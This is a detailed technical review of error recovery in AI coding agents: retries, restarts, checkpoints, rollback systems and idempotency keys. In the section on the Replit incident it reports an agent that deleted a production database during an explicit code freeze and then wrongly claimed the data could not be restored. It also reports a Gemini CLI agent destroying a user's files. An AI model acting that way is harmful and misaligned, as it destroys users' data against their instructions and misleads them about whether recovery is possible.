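*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten recent models on chains of 20 consecutive requests taken from the histories of real Python projects. Each request builds on whatever code the agent left after the previous one, and hidden tests check the result. Without feedback, the models completed 51% of the chains on average. They completed 59% when they were told only "verification failed" after each failed request and had one chance to repair their work.

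For two of the models, the researchers repeated the bare rejection after every failed repair. The share of mistakes repaired rose from 30% after one round to between 54% and 59% after eight, with little gain after the fourth. One round that named the failing tests worked about as well as three rounds of bare rejection. Without the name of a failing test to narrow the search, the agent has to look through all its work for the mistake.

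Most developers don't have hidden tests to supply these messages. Jarmak warns that such experiments measure correction under privileged supervision, not a retry policy that a team could deploy. Cuadron and Gupta argue that anyone who runs the result can tell that something is wrong, which is true of a crash but less so of a subtle calculation error. A failing test may also reveal a symptom without its cause, and repairing the wrong problem took up 39% of the wasted steps in the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied.

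Repairs can also break code that was already correct. In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, revise each short Python function three times, whether or not it was already correct. When the model received an up-to-date test report each time, 82.0% of the functions were correct after the first revision but only 67.3% after the second, even though the share that had been correct at some point rose to 84.7%.

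If q is the share of programs that are correct now, α the chance that a revision fixes a wrong one, and β the chance that it breaks a correct one, the next revision changes q by

(1 − q)α − qβ

After the first revision, 123 of these 150 runs had a correct program. The published percentages imply that the second revision fixed 4 of the 27 wrong programs (α of about 15%) and broke 26 of the 123 correct ones (β of about 21%). At those rates, another revision helps only if q, the share of programs already correct, is below α/(α + β), or about 41%, and here q was 82%.

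A harness that stops when the tests pass would avoid most of this damage, and newer models are much better at leaving correct code alone. When Cuadron and Gupta randomly rejected correct work by GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, the code still passed after about 98% of the repairs.

An outdated error message is more dangerous than a needless one. In one of Gao and colleagues' tasks, the model had corrected a cipher that shifted letters by 12 places instead of 4. When it received a test report from before the correction, it changed the shift back to 12 in all five runs. A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, broke 34 of 135 correct programs after an outdated report and 4 after a current one. A harness can prevent this by recording which version of the code each report describes and discarding reports that don't match the current version.

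### Restarting the task afresh

A restart clears the false beliefs an agent has built up during a run. It also discards whatever the agent got right, so it is worth doing only if the next run is likely to go better.

*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) gives three reasons why a run may fail: the issue may be too hard for most models, the model may be too weak, or this particular attempt may have gone wrong. Only in the last case should the run be restarted. If the model is too weak, a stronger one should take over, and if the issue is too hard, it should be handed to a person or abandoned.

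Bad runs seem to be common. In a set of 522 issues that two older Llama models each attempted at least four times, differences between issues explained 53% of the variation in outcomes, and differences between runs of the same model on the same issue explained 42%. But an average success rate can make a restart look more promising than it is. Suppose half of all issues are easy, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The agent succeeds half the time overall, but nine in ten of its failures are on hard issues, so a second attempt after a failure succeeds only 18% of the time.

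*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* tested restarts on SWE-bench Verified. Its monitor stopped runs that looked likely to fail, but at the setting used, it also stopped about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded. Restarting the stopped runs from scratch raised Qwen3.6-27B's success rate only from 66.6% to 66.8%. Some of the runs that would have succeeded presumably failed the second time, which cancelled out much of the gain.

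The rate rose to 71.8% when the new run could inspect the earlier run's edits and apply or ignore them. Failed runs therefore often contain useful work, and rollback is another way to keep it, since it returns only part of the way to the start. The researchers passed on the edits rather than a written summary because they had found that long summaries tended to lock the new run into the old reasoning.

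Handing the task to a different model may help mainly because it adds another attempt. Suppose model A has a 70% chance of solving any given issue and model B has a 60% chance. One attempt by each solves 88% of issues, but two attempts by A solve 91%. Shi and Assunção found a similar pattern in real results from seven models. Passing every failure to the same second model solved 6.9 percentage points more issues than the best single model, while choosing a model for each issue in advance gained only 0.4 points. All seven models failed on the same 64 of the 500 issues, which accounted for 45% of all failures.

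### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Let p be the chance that one attempt is correct, and suppose the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one is correct is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.4, five attempts include a correct one 92% of the time. The user benefits only if something identifies it.

Suppose the harness keeps trying until an acceptance check, such as a test suite, passes the work. The check passes all correct work and a share f of wrong work. A single attempt then passes with probability p + (1 − p)f, and the chance that work which passes is correct is

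p / (p + (1 − p)f)

This expression doesn't include k, the number of attempts, so extra attempts make it more likely that something will pass without making the work that passes more likely to be right.

For p = 0.4 and f = 0.2, 77% of accepted work is correct. The table shows what the user receives as the limit on attempts rises. The last column is for a task the agent cannot solve (p = 0).

| Attempts allowed | Correct work delivered | Wrong work delivered | Nothing delivered | Wrong work delivered if p = 0 |
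|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 12% | 48% | 20% |
| 2 | 59% | 18% | 23% | 36% |
| 3 | 68% | 21% | 11% | 49% |
| 5 | 75% | 22% | 3% | 67% |
| No limit | 77% | 23% | 0% | 100% |

The check accepts a single attempt 52% of the time. With five attempts, it accepts something about 97% of the time. Correct deliveries rise from 40% to 75%, and wrong ones from 12% to about 22%. Each extra attempt adds about 3.3 correct deliveries for every wrong one, so retries are worthwhile unless a wrong delivery does more than 3.3 times as much harm as a correct one does good.

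On an impossible task, retries only do harm. Allowing five attempts instead of one raises the chance of a false acceptance from 20% to 67%.

### Why real attempts aren't independent

The calculation assumes every task is equally hard. An agent with a 40% success rate might instead solve half of its tasks 80% of the time and the other half never. If f is still 0.2, a single attempt delivers correct work on 40% of tasks and wrong work on 12%, as before. Five attempts deliver correct work on 48% of tasks and wrong work on 36%. Most of the retries go to tasks the agent can't solve, so the share of accepted work that is correct falls from 77% to 57%.

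Real agents find some tasks harder than others, so retries help less than the average success rate suggests. In Mehta's experiment, 44% of GPT-5's patches passed the tests. If the tasks had been equally hard, about 94% of them would have had at least one success in five attempts, but only 62% did. In Cuadron and Gupta's benchmark, the chance of completing a chain was 51%. If the chains had been equally hard, more than 99% would have had at least one success in eight attempts, but only 71% did.

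Attempts by the same model also share its mistakes. If a request is easy to misread, the model may misread it the same way each time, and any tests it writes may contain the same misunderstanding. A majority vote among the attempts doesn't help when most of them are wrong for the same reason.

Repeating a weak test does not improve it either. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a SWE-bench task on the plotting library seaborn, where a function must handle missing values in its two inputs, x and y. The test covers only the case where both have missing values, so a patch that handles only this case will pass. For that mistake, f is 1, whatever the average is. According to the same paper, agents can pass without fixing the issue in 5.3% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 7.7% of SWE-bench Lite tasks.

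### pass@k and pass^k

Benchmarks summarise repeated attempts with two measures. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If attempts are independent and each has the same probability p of success on every task, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. With p = 0.4 and three attempts, pass@k is 78% and pass^k is 6%. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) traces pass@k to Chen and colleagues (2021) and pass^k to τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark for agents that use tools.

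The gap is large for coding agents too. *SWE Atlas* (2026) ran each agent three times per task, and pass@3 scores (at least one run succeeds) were two to three times as high as pass^3 scores (all three succeed).

For a user who runs an agent once, the relevant measure is pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt. Pass@k and pass^k are equal when k = 1. Pass@k for larger k is relevant only to someone who will make k attempts and can recognise a correct one. Pass^k is more useful for a recurring job, such as a nightly update, where every run has to work. If a benchmark reports only pass@5, the success rate of a single run is probably lower, and the score alone doesn't show how much lower.

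### Resampling with imperfect checks

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (earlier titled "Inference Scaling fLaws"), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue that an imperfect check limits how much retries can help. They were responding to the hope that a weak model could match a strong one by generating solutions until one passed the tests.

In one experiment, models wrote short Python functions from the HumanEval benchmark, with at least 200 attempts per task. Solutions that passed HumanEval's own tests were accepted, and a much larger set of tests then determined whether they were correct. Weaker models had a higher share of wrong solutions among those accepted. For several models, this share was so high that even unlimited attempts could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o.

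Stroebl and colleagues also scored solutions, giving one point for a correct solution and subtracting a fixed penalty for a false acceptance, a wrong solution that passed. With a penalty of four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined, even if computation was free. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to use the model at all. The share of false acceptances rose with the number of attempts because the models solved the easy tasks quickly, which left the hard ones for later attempts.

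The exact limits probably don't carry over to current agents, because the models are old, the functions are short, and false acceptances rose steeply for some models but gradually for others. But the ceiling follows from the arithmetic, so it applies to any agent whose check sometimes passes wrong work.

Later experiments on whole repositories usually generate a fixed number of patches and have a trained model, called a verifier, choose one. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) reports that, with 16 patches per issue from Qwen3-32B, choosing at random solved 22.6% of issues, while always choosing the best patch would have solved 51.4%.

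Actual verifiers capture only part of that gain. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) generated 32 attempts per issue and reported gains of up to 7.9%, well short of perfect selection. *SWE-World* (2026) raised the success rate on SWE-bench Verified more, from 55.0% with one attempt to 68.2% with eight. Two earlier verifiers reached only about 59.5% on the same attempts, so the difference came entirely from the quality of the selection. One of these earlier verifiers gained almost nothing after the fifth attempt.

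### Self-correction without outside feedback

An agent can also reconsider its work when no test has failed and nobody has complained. In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that models often failed to correct their own reasoning in this way and sometimes made it worse, while reliable outside feedback improved it. Jarmak considers this strong evidence about models of that time, but not an estimate for every current coding system.

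Newer evidence from coding agents mostly agrees with the 2023 result. In Cuadron and Gupta's benchmark, a fresh start on the same code helped only if the agent also learned that verification had failed. When the ten models reviewed finished code with no indication of who wrote it, they were right 53% of the time. Seven of them accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations, and the other three rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

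A reviewer like this adds little to a retry loop. If p is 0.4 and the reviewer accepts 77% of wrong work, accepted work is correct at most 46% of the time, compared with 40% without review. Jarmak points out that a separate call doesn't by itself make a second model's opinion outside feedback. The reviewer has to observe something new, for instance by running the program.

More time to think is not a reliable substitute either. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks that included SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Whenever an agent tried to finish, the harness prompted it to keep working until it had used a set allowance of text. As the allowance grew, accuracy generally improved at first, then levelled off or fell, and agents failed some tasks that they had solved with a smaller allowance. Part of this is chance, because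 each allowance was tested in a new run.

Gao and colleagues compared self-assessment with tests by replaying 900 recorded runs of Qwen2.5-7B under different stopping rules. When the loop stopped as soon as the model declared its code correct, it accepted a program in 99.8% of runs, and 29.5% of the accepted programs were wrong. When the program also had to pass the visible tests, the loop accepted a program in 79.7% of runs, and 2.4% of those were wrong. The stricter rule also produced a correct program in more runs (77.8% versus 70.3%), because a failed test gave the model another chance to fix code it would otherwise have submitted.

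## Rollback of files, processes and context

Rollback can return a run to a point just before a mistake, so the agent keeps the earlier work that a restart would discard. This requires a checkpoint from that point that covers every kind of state the mistake changed.

A coding run builds up state in three places. Files on disk include the agent's edits, installed packages, caches and temporary data. Running processes, such as a test server or an open Python session, hold state in memory. The agent's context, the text the model receives at each step, contains the model's only record of what it has done and found.

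### Git commits and agent checkpoints

A Git commit saves only the files that a developer or an agent adds to it. It leaves out files that Git is configured to ignore, often local settings and build output, and it doesn't save processes or the conversation.

Vaughan's *Error Recovery and Rollback Patterns for Codex CLI* describes ways to use Git to guard against an agent's bad changes. A developer can put the agent on a throwaway branch (a separate line of commits) and delete the branch if the work is bad. A worktree, which is a second working directory attached to the same repository, lets the developer keep working in one directory while the agent works in the other. Vaughan describes the throwaway branch as all-or-nothing, which is awkward when one turn has changed thirty files and only two are wrong. A community tool, DiffBack, copies the files before the agent starts and lets the developer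 accept or reject each changed file afterward.

Many coding agents also save checkpoints of their own, but these cover different things.

| Tool | When it saves | Files it restores | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git | When someone commits | Committed files | Unchanged |
| Claude Code | Before each user prompt | Files changed with its editing tools | Restored if the user chooses |
| Gemini CLI | Before each approved file edit | Project files | Restored |
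| Cline | After each edit or command | Project files | Unchanged |
| Codex `thread/rollback` | Every turn | None | Drops the last turns |

None of the five restores running processes.

The timing of checkpoints matters more as runs get longer. Claude Code saves one before each user prompt, and GitHub describes the same schedule for its Copilot CLI. Rewinding to a prompt may therefore discard a whole run. Cline takes a snapshot every time it changes a file or runs a command, according to its *Checkpoints*, so a developer can return to the middle of a run.

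Checkpoints can also cover less than a developer expects. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's checkpoints don't track changes made by shell commands, so a rewind can't restore a file that the agent deleted with `rm`. They miss most edits by subagents, which are helpers started by a main agent, and they skip files that are links. In the incident with the Windows junctions, a script deleted the files, so these checkpoints would have been little help.

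The Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, takes a broader snapshot. Google's *Checkpointing* explains that the agent commits the project's files to a hidden Git repository in the user's home directory and saves the conversation and the edit it was about to make. Restoring the checkpoint brings back the files and the conversation, then proposes the same edit again. The feature is off by default.

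A checkpoint also has to survive the mistake, unlike the PocketOS backups that disappeared with their volume.

### Files restored without the conversation

Anthropic's toolkit for building agents has a function that rewinds files. Anthropic notes that it leaves the conversation intact, which can cause trouble on the next request.

Suppose the agent from the search example adds a check that handles empty queries, writes a test for it, and sees every test pass. In the same turn, it also changes the output format, which the developer doesn't want. The developer restores the files to their state at the start of the turn but keeps the conversation, then asks the agent to treat queries that contain only spaces as empty.

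The agent's context still includes a working check for empty queries, so the agent adds one line that strips the spaces before the search begins. This would be a good fix if the check were still there, but the restore removed it, so a search for spaces becomes an empty search and crashes. The restore also removed the test for empty searches, so the test suite may still pass.

An agent that rereads the file first will probably notice the discrepancy. A harness can make this more likely by adding a list of the restored files to the prompt.

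Restoring only the conversation creates the opposite mismatch. OpenAI's *Codex App Server* documents `thread/rollback`, a command that drops the last few turns from the agent's context. The note that accompanied the command, *feat(app-server): thread/rollback API (#8454)*, says that any program using it has to revert the files itself. Otherwise the agent finds edits on disk that it has no record of making. OpenAI removed an earlier Codex command, `/undo`, which restored files but left the context unchanged.

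*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar mismatch between files and running processes. If a tool restores only the files, a live process still holds the later contents in memory. For example, a web server that has loaded a fix may keep running it after the rollback removes it from disk, and a test against that server will pass.

### Undoing a command that fails

The simplest automatic rule is to undo any command that reports failure. Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, borrows this rule from database transactions, which either complete or leave no trace. If S_t is the state before a command C and Δ_C is the change C makes, the next state is

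S_{t+1} = S_t + Δ_C if C succeeds, and S_{t+1} = S_t if C fails.

Yan's wrapper sorts each command into one of three groups. It immediately runs commands on a safe list, such as listing a directory, and blocks known destructive commands, such as deleting the entire disk. For any other command, such as installing a package, it copies the workspace, runs the command and reads the exit code. If the code is zero, the wrapper deletes the copy. Otherwise, it restores the workspace from the copy.

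In Yan's tests, the wrapper rolled back all 20 failed commands, blocked all 20 destructive ones, and kept the results of all 20 valid changes. The tests show that the mechanism works as designed, but they are weak evidence of its value to a coding agent, because they used a tiny model with about 26 million parameters and ten prepared scenarios, and didn't measure whether the agent completed more tasks. In a 250 MB project, the wrapper increased package installation time from 4.69 to 6.51 seconds. Yan gives the overhead as 14.5%, but those times imply about 39%. Copying takes longer as the project grows.

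The larger problem is that the wrapper treats an exit code of zero as success. A command that replaces the wrong text in a file returns zero, so the wrapper keeps the change and deletes the only copy of the original. The wrapper can also discard a mostly correct edit. If one command edits a file and then runs the tests, a single failing test makes the exit code nonzero, and the wrapper discards the edit even though it might have needed only a small correction.

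Undoing the latest command also doesn't help if the mistake came earlier. When GPT-5 built its website in the wrong folder, the wrapper would have undone only the failed attempt to stage the files. That attempt had changed nothing, so every page would have stayed in the wrong folder.

A harness can keep older checkpoints for such cases. *HerAgent* (2026) does this when installing the software that a project needs. It divides the installation into blocks and saves a checkpoint after each block that passes validation. When block i fails, the agent tries fixes in the live container, adds a successful fix to the block's script, and reruns the whole block from the last validated checkpoint. If the evidence suggests that an earlier block j caused the failure, the harness restores the checkpoint from before j and discards all later ones.

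Older checkpoints could also recover correct patches that the agent later breaks. *Termination Lag* (2026) tracks such cases. Kim and colleagues calculate that freezing every edit that passed the tests would have saved all five of their exact matches. However, they identified the passing edits using the benchmark's own tests, which an agent doesn't normally have.

### Restoring files and memory together

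DeltaBox restores files and process memory together. Dong and colleagues built it for tree search, in which a program repeatedly returns to earlier points to try different continuations. In their recorded searches on SWE-bench Verified tasks, each run saved about 26 checkpoints and restored about 28, so even a one-second delay per operation added up.

The design relies on how little changes between checkpoints. An average step altered about 12% of process memory and 0.005% of file data, but most existing tools copy far more.

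DeltaBox keeps files in a stack of layers, of which only the top one is writable. To save a checkpoint, it freezes the top layer and adds an empty one above it for later edits. To roll back, it switches to the chosen checkpoint's stack in about 0.2 milliseconds.

DeltaBox saves a process's memory with fork, an operating-system function that creates a second process sharing the first one's memory. The operating system copies a piece of memory only when one of the processes changes it. DeltaBox freezes the second process as a template and forks it again to restore the saved state. It also writes an image of the process to disk in case it has to delete the template to free memory.

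DeltaBox saves a checkpoint only after the agent has finished an action, so no file is half-written and the saved files match the saved process state. During a restore, the process can't continue until its files are back in place.

| Method | State restored | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git worktree | Files | 100 ms to 1 s | 100 ms to 1 s |
| Copying the directory | Files | 100 ms to 10 s | 100 ms to 10 s |
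| CubeSandbox (virtual machine) | Files and memory | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| E2B (virtual machine) | Files and memory | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| DeltaBox | Files and memory | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |

If the template is gone, DeltaBox takes 9.29 ms to restore from the image on disk. Saving takes 10.83 ms, but the agent doesn't wait for it because it happens while the model is generating its next reply. When Dong and colleagues replayed 12 searches, DeltaBox added 1% to 2% to the time taken by the model and its actions. E2B added 64% to 86%, and CubeSandbox added 74% to 104%.

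At this speed, a harness can save a checkpoint after nearly every action. It can also save one before running the tests and restore it afterward, so that temporary files from the tests don't build up in the project. However, DeltaBox does not roll back changes to remote systems or to files in its virtual machine that are outside the task's repository.

Fast restoration also doesn't determine which earlier state to restore. In a tree search, the search program picks one by comparing scores. The restored process then continues from there with no sign that a rollback has happened, so the agent may well make the same choice again unless the harness tells it what went wrong.

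### How AgentRewind works

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets the agent choose the restore point and carry a note back to it. The system sits between the agent and its tools, and a rollback has four stages.

As the agent runs, AgentRewind logs every model reply and tool result and saves the workspace in a Git repository outside the project. Each checkpoint is a pair, d_t = (c_t, s_t), where c_t is the agent's context at step t and s_t is the workspace at that step.

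The agent then decides whether to return to an earlier checkpoint. It has a tool that lists up to 80 of them, each with a short summary of what the agent did there and which files changed. After a rejected submission, the agent is prompted to choose between repairing its current work and returning to a checkpoint.

If the agent returns, it names a checkpoint d_k and writes a note about the attempt it is abandoning. The note might record an assumption that proved false or a strategy to try instead. AgentRewind adds the note to M, the collection of notes from all earlier rollbacks.

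Finally, AgentRewind restores the workspace to s_k, cuts the context back to c_k and inserts M into it as a single message. The agent continues from there. AgentRewind reads the steps before the checkpoint from its log and does not run them again, so a command that sent a request doesn't send it again.

AgentRewind restores only the workspace directory, not running processes or anything outside the workspace. It also skips some files in the workspace, including those that hold passwords and keys.

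### Results on MettleBench

Zhuang and colleagues also built MettleBench, a benchmark of 82 tasks adapted from five existing benchmarks. Each task has 5 to 12 requirements, and work on one can ruin work on another. In one task, the agent has to recover lost commits from a Git repository and remove leaked passwords from its history. Removing the passwords involves discarding old commits that no branch points to. The lost commits are among these, so an agent that removes the passwords first destroys the work it was supposed to recover.

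The requirements form an ordered checklist that the agent never sees. Whenever it submits its work, a program goes through the list and reports the first item that fails. The run ends when every item passes or when five submissions in a row fail on the same item.

The study compared four strategies, with three runs of each.

| Strategy after a rejected submission | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
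| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Restart from the beginning with a record of past failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Continue, with a model that blocks unsafe actions | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| Rewind with AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

With GPT-5.4, rewinding raised the success rate by 25.6 percentage points over continuing. The gain was 23.2 and 15.8 points under two other harnesses. The gain was modest on tasks that normally took few steps and much larger on the rest, as expected if long runs leave more damage. Rewinding's lead over restarting is less certain for GPT-5.4 mini, where the difference in success rate wasn't statistically significant.

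In a separate, better-controlled experiment, Zhuang and colleagues made two identical copies of each of 50 runs that had failed when the agent continued without rewinding. Both copies received the same advice to try a different approach, but only one could rewind, using AgentRewind. The agents that could rewind completed 15 of the 50 tasks, and the others completed 4.

The study also removed one part of AgentRewind at a time, using GPT-5.4.

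| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Complete AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Context not restored | 65.9% |
| No notes from abandoned attempts | 51.2% |
| Workspace not restored | 43.9% |

Two of these versions did worse than the 62.2% the agent achieved by continuing without a rollback. When AgentRewind restored the context but not the workspace, the agent lost its record of changes that were still on disk, much as it would after a conversation-only rollback in Codex. Restoring the workspace but not the context worked better, at about three tasks above continuing. However, the agent in that version had chosen the rollback itself, so it had more warning than an agent whose user restores some files without telling it.

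The notes may have mattered more here than they would in ordinary use, because the model ran at a temperature of zero, where it always picks the most probable next word. An agent that returns to the same state at that setting, with nothing new in its context, is especially likely to repeat itself.

On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, the agent solved 78.7% by continuing, 70.8% by restarting and 83.1% by rewinding. Rewinding gained only about four tasks over continuing. Restarting had helped on MettleBench but did worse than continuing here, possibly because fewer of these runs had damaged their workspace beyond repair, so restarting mainly discarded good work.

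### The overwritten image files

One MettleBench task shows why the choice of restore point matters. GPT-5.4 mini had to repair part of Astropy, an astronomy library that reads images in the FITS format, and produce a catalogue of image files. Six of the files were deliberately malformed and had to stay unchanged, because the repaired library was supposed to keep rejecting them.

The agent that could only continue first repaired the library correctly, then ran the catalogue program in the wrong mode, which "fixed" the six malformed files by overwriting them with valid images. The agent later made new malformed files, which the library rejected as required, but their contents didn't match the originals. The agent ended up meeting 9 of the 10 requirements.

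The agent that restarted got the original files back each time but lost its repairs to the library and had to redo them. It restarted 26 times and failed in various ways, such as by leaving out a required changelog entry. Its final attempt met 8 requirements.

With AgentRewind, the agent also ran the catalogue program in the wrong mode. It then returned to the checkpoint just before it ran the program, which restored the six files and kept the repairs. Its note recorded what the wrong mode had done. The agent ran the program again in the correct mode and met all 10 requirements.

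### What the hidden checklist supplied

In each of these experiments, the agent learned from an outside check that its work had failed, and the feedback was fairly specific. In the task with the leaked passwords, for example, the agent could learn that its scanner still reported the wrong statistics for a reference repository. Cuadron and Gupta found that such detail makes a large difference to repairs, and it presumably also helps an agent choose a restore point.

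All the strategies in the study received the same feedback, so the comparison is fair and provides good evidence that an agent that knows it has failed does better if it can go back. It doesn't show how often an agent would go back without being told it had failed. In ordinary use, the first submission usually ends the run, so the agent in the Astropy task might have handed over the damaged images. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that AgentRewind relies on external validation to identify a stalled run.

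### The Replit incident

An agent can also be wrong about whether recovery is possible. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted his production database during a code freeze, when he had told it not to change anything.

When Lemkin asked about restoring the data, the agent replied that a rollback was impossible in this case and that it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried anyway, and on July 19 he wrote, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," in a post that the AI Incident Database reproduces. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually and suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about the recovery options. The Stack quotes a description of Replit's rollback that includes database changes, which contradicts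 the agent's answer.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones and improve its rollback system. Replit's *Data recovery* now describes how to restore the development database from a checkpoint and the production database to a chosen point in time.

Vanlightly's *Remediation* compares this case with one in which a user asked the Gemini CLI to move his files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent proceeded, assuming it had worked, and destroyed the files by moving them one by one to the nonexistent folder. When the user asked it to undo this, the agent, still assuming the folder existed, looked for the files there.

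Vanlightly concludes that recovery should not depend on the agent, because the false belief that caused the damage also misleads the attempt to repair it. AgentRewind is consistent with this even though its agent chooses when and where to go back, because a separate program records the checkpoints it chooses from and does the restoring. Lemkin's agent, by contrast, answered from its own beliefs about what Replit could restore, and he got his data back only because he ignored the answer.

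## Effects that rollback cannot undo

An external effect is a change in a system that the harness cannot restore, so it remains after any rollback of the agent's own files, processes and context. A sent email is an example, because the harness has no earlier version of the recipient's inbox. Replit, by contrast, could restore Lemkin's database because it had kept earlier versions.

AgentRewind restores only the agent's context and workspace, so it would not undo changes the agent made to outside systems. A payment changes the bank's records, and an email leaves a copy on the recipient's mail server. Deleting a published package from a public registry doesn't remove the copies that other developers have already installed. A call to another company's service can change data that company stores, as in the PocketOS deletion.

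### How a restored agent repeats an action

Rollback works best when it restores the context along with the files, as the AgentRewind experiments showed. But the context is often the agent's only record of what it has sent. Suppose the harness saves a checkpoint at step 10, and the agent pays an invoice at step 11 and ruins its workspace at step 14. After a return to step 10, the files and the context are consistent, but neither records the payment, so the agent will probably pay the invoice again. A note like the ones AgentRewind carries back could prevent this if the agent mentioned the payment in it.

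In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent repeats actions after a restore. They used Claude Code running the model Qwen3-32B, connected to simulated services including a bank and a cloud provider. The agent carried out the same action twice in all 10 runs with a restore and in none of the 10 runs without one. They also collected problem reports about tool calls from 12 agent frameworks and found that none guarantees that an action happens exactly once. An attacker could exploit some of these weaknesses, for instance to obtain a second payment.

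Agents can also repeat actions without a rollback. If a block of code makes several calls and fails halfway, the earlier calls have already taken effect, and rerunning the block repeats them. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, examined such cases in recorded runs on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps. In 30 of 143 confirmed cases, the agent's recovery did harm that remained at the end of the run. After weighting the sample, they estimate the rate at about 25%. Twenty of the 30 harmful recoveries duplicated something, 4 deleted user data, and 6 made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. Most of the runs came from older or small models, and nearly all the cases involved a shopping app, so the rate may be quite different for current coding agents.

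### Idempotency keys

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a price to $10 is idempotent, but charging a customer $10 is not. An idempotency key is a unique label that the sender attaches to a request to make an operation like this charge safe to repeat. The service stores the label with the result, and if another request has the same label, it returns the stored result instead of acting again.

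An ordinary program can generate the key once, save it, and resend the same request until it gets a reply. An agent's model writes each request anew, so a retry may change the wording, the details or the key. Setting the model's temperature to zero doesn't fully prevent this, because small rounding differences in the hardware can still change its output.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how well idempotency keys prevent duplicate operations by agents in a simulation with faults such as timeouts. In an experiment with four recent models, offering a key on every operation that needed one cut the share of episodes with a duplicate, among those with a fault, from 28% to 4%. Agents repeated a delayed request with its original key 432 times without causing a duplicate. The two times an agent made up a new key for the repeat, the operation was duplicated.

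Checking whether an action has happened is a weaker protection. Suppose a payment request times out and the agent finds no payment in the bank's records. The agent can't tell whether the request was lost or is still on its way. It has to resend a lost request to finish the task, but if it resends one that is still on its way, the customer may pay twice. Li proves that no strategy based only on checking can rule this out unless there is a known limit on the delay. The leading models duplicated an action in 0.5% of episodes when only the reply was lost, but in 56% when the original request was still on its way.

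These agents still had the earlier request and the error message in their context. A restored agent may have neither, in which case it can't copy the key from the request or see the timeout error that would prompt it to check. The 4% figure is therefore probably too optimistic for restores.

### A database created twice

Suppose a developer asks an agent to set up a test database for the search program at a cloud provider.

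1. The harness saves a checkpoint at step 8.
2. At step 9, the agent asks the provider to create a database named "search-test" and attaches the key "k-71". The provider creates it, starts charging for it and returns its address.
3. The agent writes the address into a settings file, then damages several other files.
4. The harness restores the files and the context to step 8, which removes both the address and the agent's record of the request.
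5. The agent asks for a database again, but this time it chooses the name "search-dev" and the key "k-94".

The provider receives a valid request with a new name and a new key, so it creates another database. The developer now pays for both. The project refers only to "search-dev", which works, so the tests pass. If the agent had reused the first name, a provider that requires unique names would have returned an error, revealing the original database.

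The harness could generate the key instead of leaving it to the model. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* computes it from the agent's identity, the type of action, the contents of the request and the time period. An identical request within the same period would get the same key, but the new database name would produce a new one.

In Trofimov and Novikov's recordings, comparing the contents of requests would have caught 96 of 113 duplicated actions. Of the 17 it would have missed, 13 came from a task in which the agent saved copies of one address under new names. A looser comparison that ignored names would have caught those too, but it would treat any two addresses as the same. Even the strict comparison matched 250 calls that the task required, such as adding a product to the cart again after emptying it. A harness that blocked every match could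 therefore stop legitimate work.

### Recording released effects

A harness can log every external effect it releases and keep the log outside the state that a rollback restores. In their study of long-running agents, Wang and colleagues note that agent frameworks often keep no such record. With a log, the harness could respond to the restored agent's request with the address of the original database, and the agent could continue from there.

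This works only if every call that changes an outside system passes through the harness, and the harness can recognise when two requests have the same purpose. *ACRFence* proposes that a language model compare each new request with the log, ignoring a changed reference number but blocking a changed recipient. The team has not yet built this, and the model could misjudge a request. *Mnemosyne* (2026) instead ties each payment to the obligation it settles, such as the deposit on a particular hotel booking. It rejects or escalates another charge for the same deposit even if the agent supplies a new key. This is more dependable, but somebody has to define the obligations.

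The log can also be incomplete. If the harness crashes after sending a request but before recording the reply, the log won't show whether the request took effect. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that resends such a request only if there is evidence that the earlier attempt did not complete. Otherwise, the system marks the effect for review or compensation.

### Holding effects until a commit point

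Under delayed commit, the harness holds outgoing effects, such as emails, until a commit point, when it accepts a stage of the work as final and releases them. A rollback before that point can discard an email still in the queue.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) handles each tool according to whether its effects can be delayed and whether they can be undone. It queues an email and tells the agent that it has done so. It sends a hotel booking immediately and cancels it if the stage later fails. The team tested the system on 500 emails that should not go out because the surrounding work had failed or its plan had changed.

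| Method | Unwanted emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation after a failure | 400 |
| Replay from a checkpoint | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the effect misclassified | 300 |

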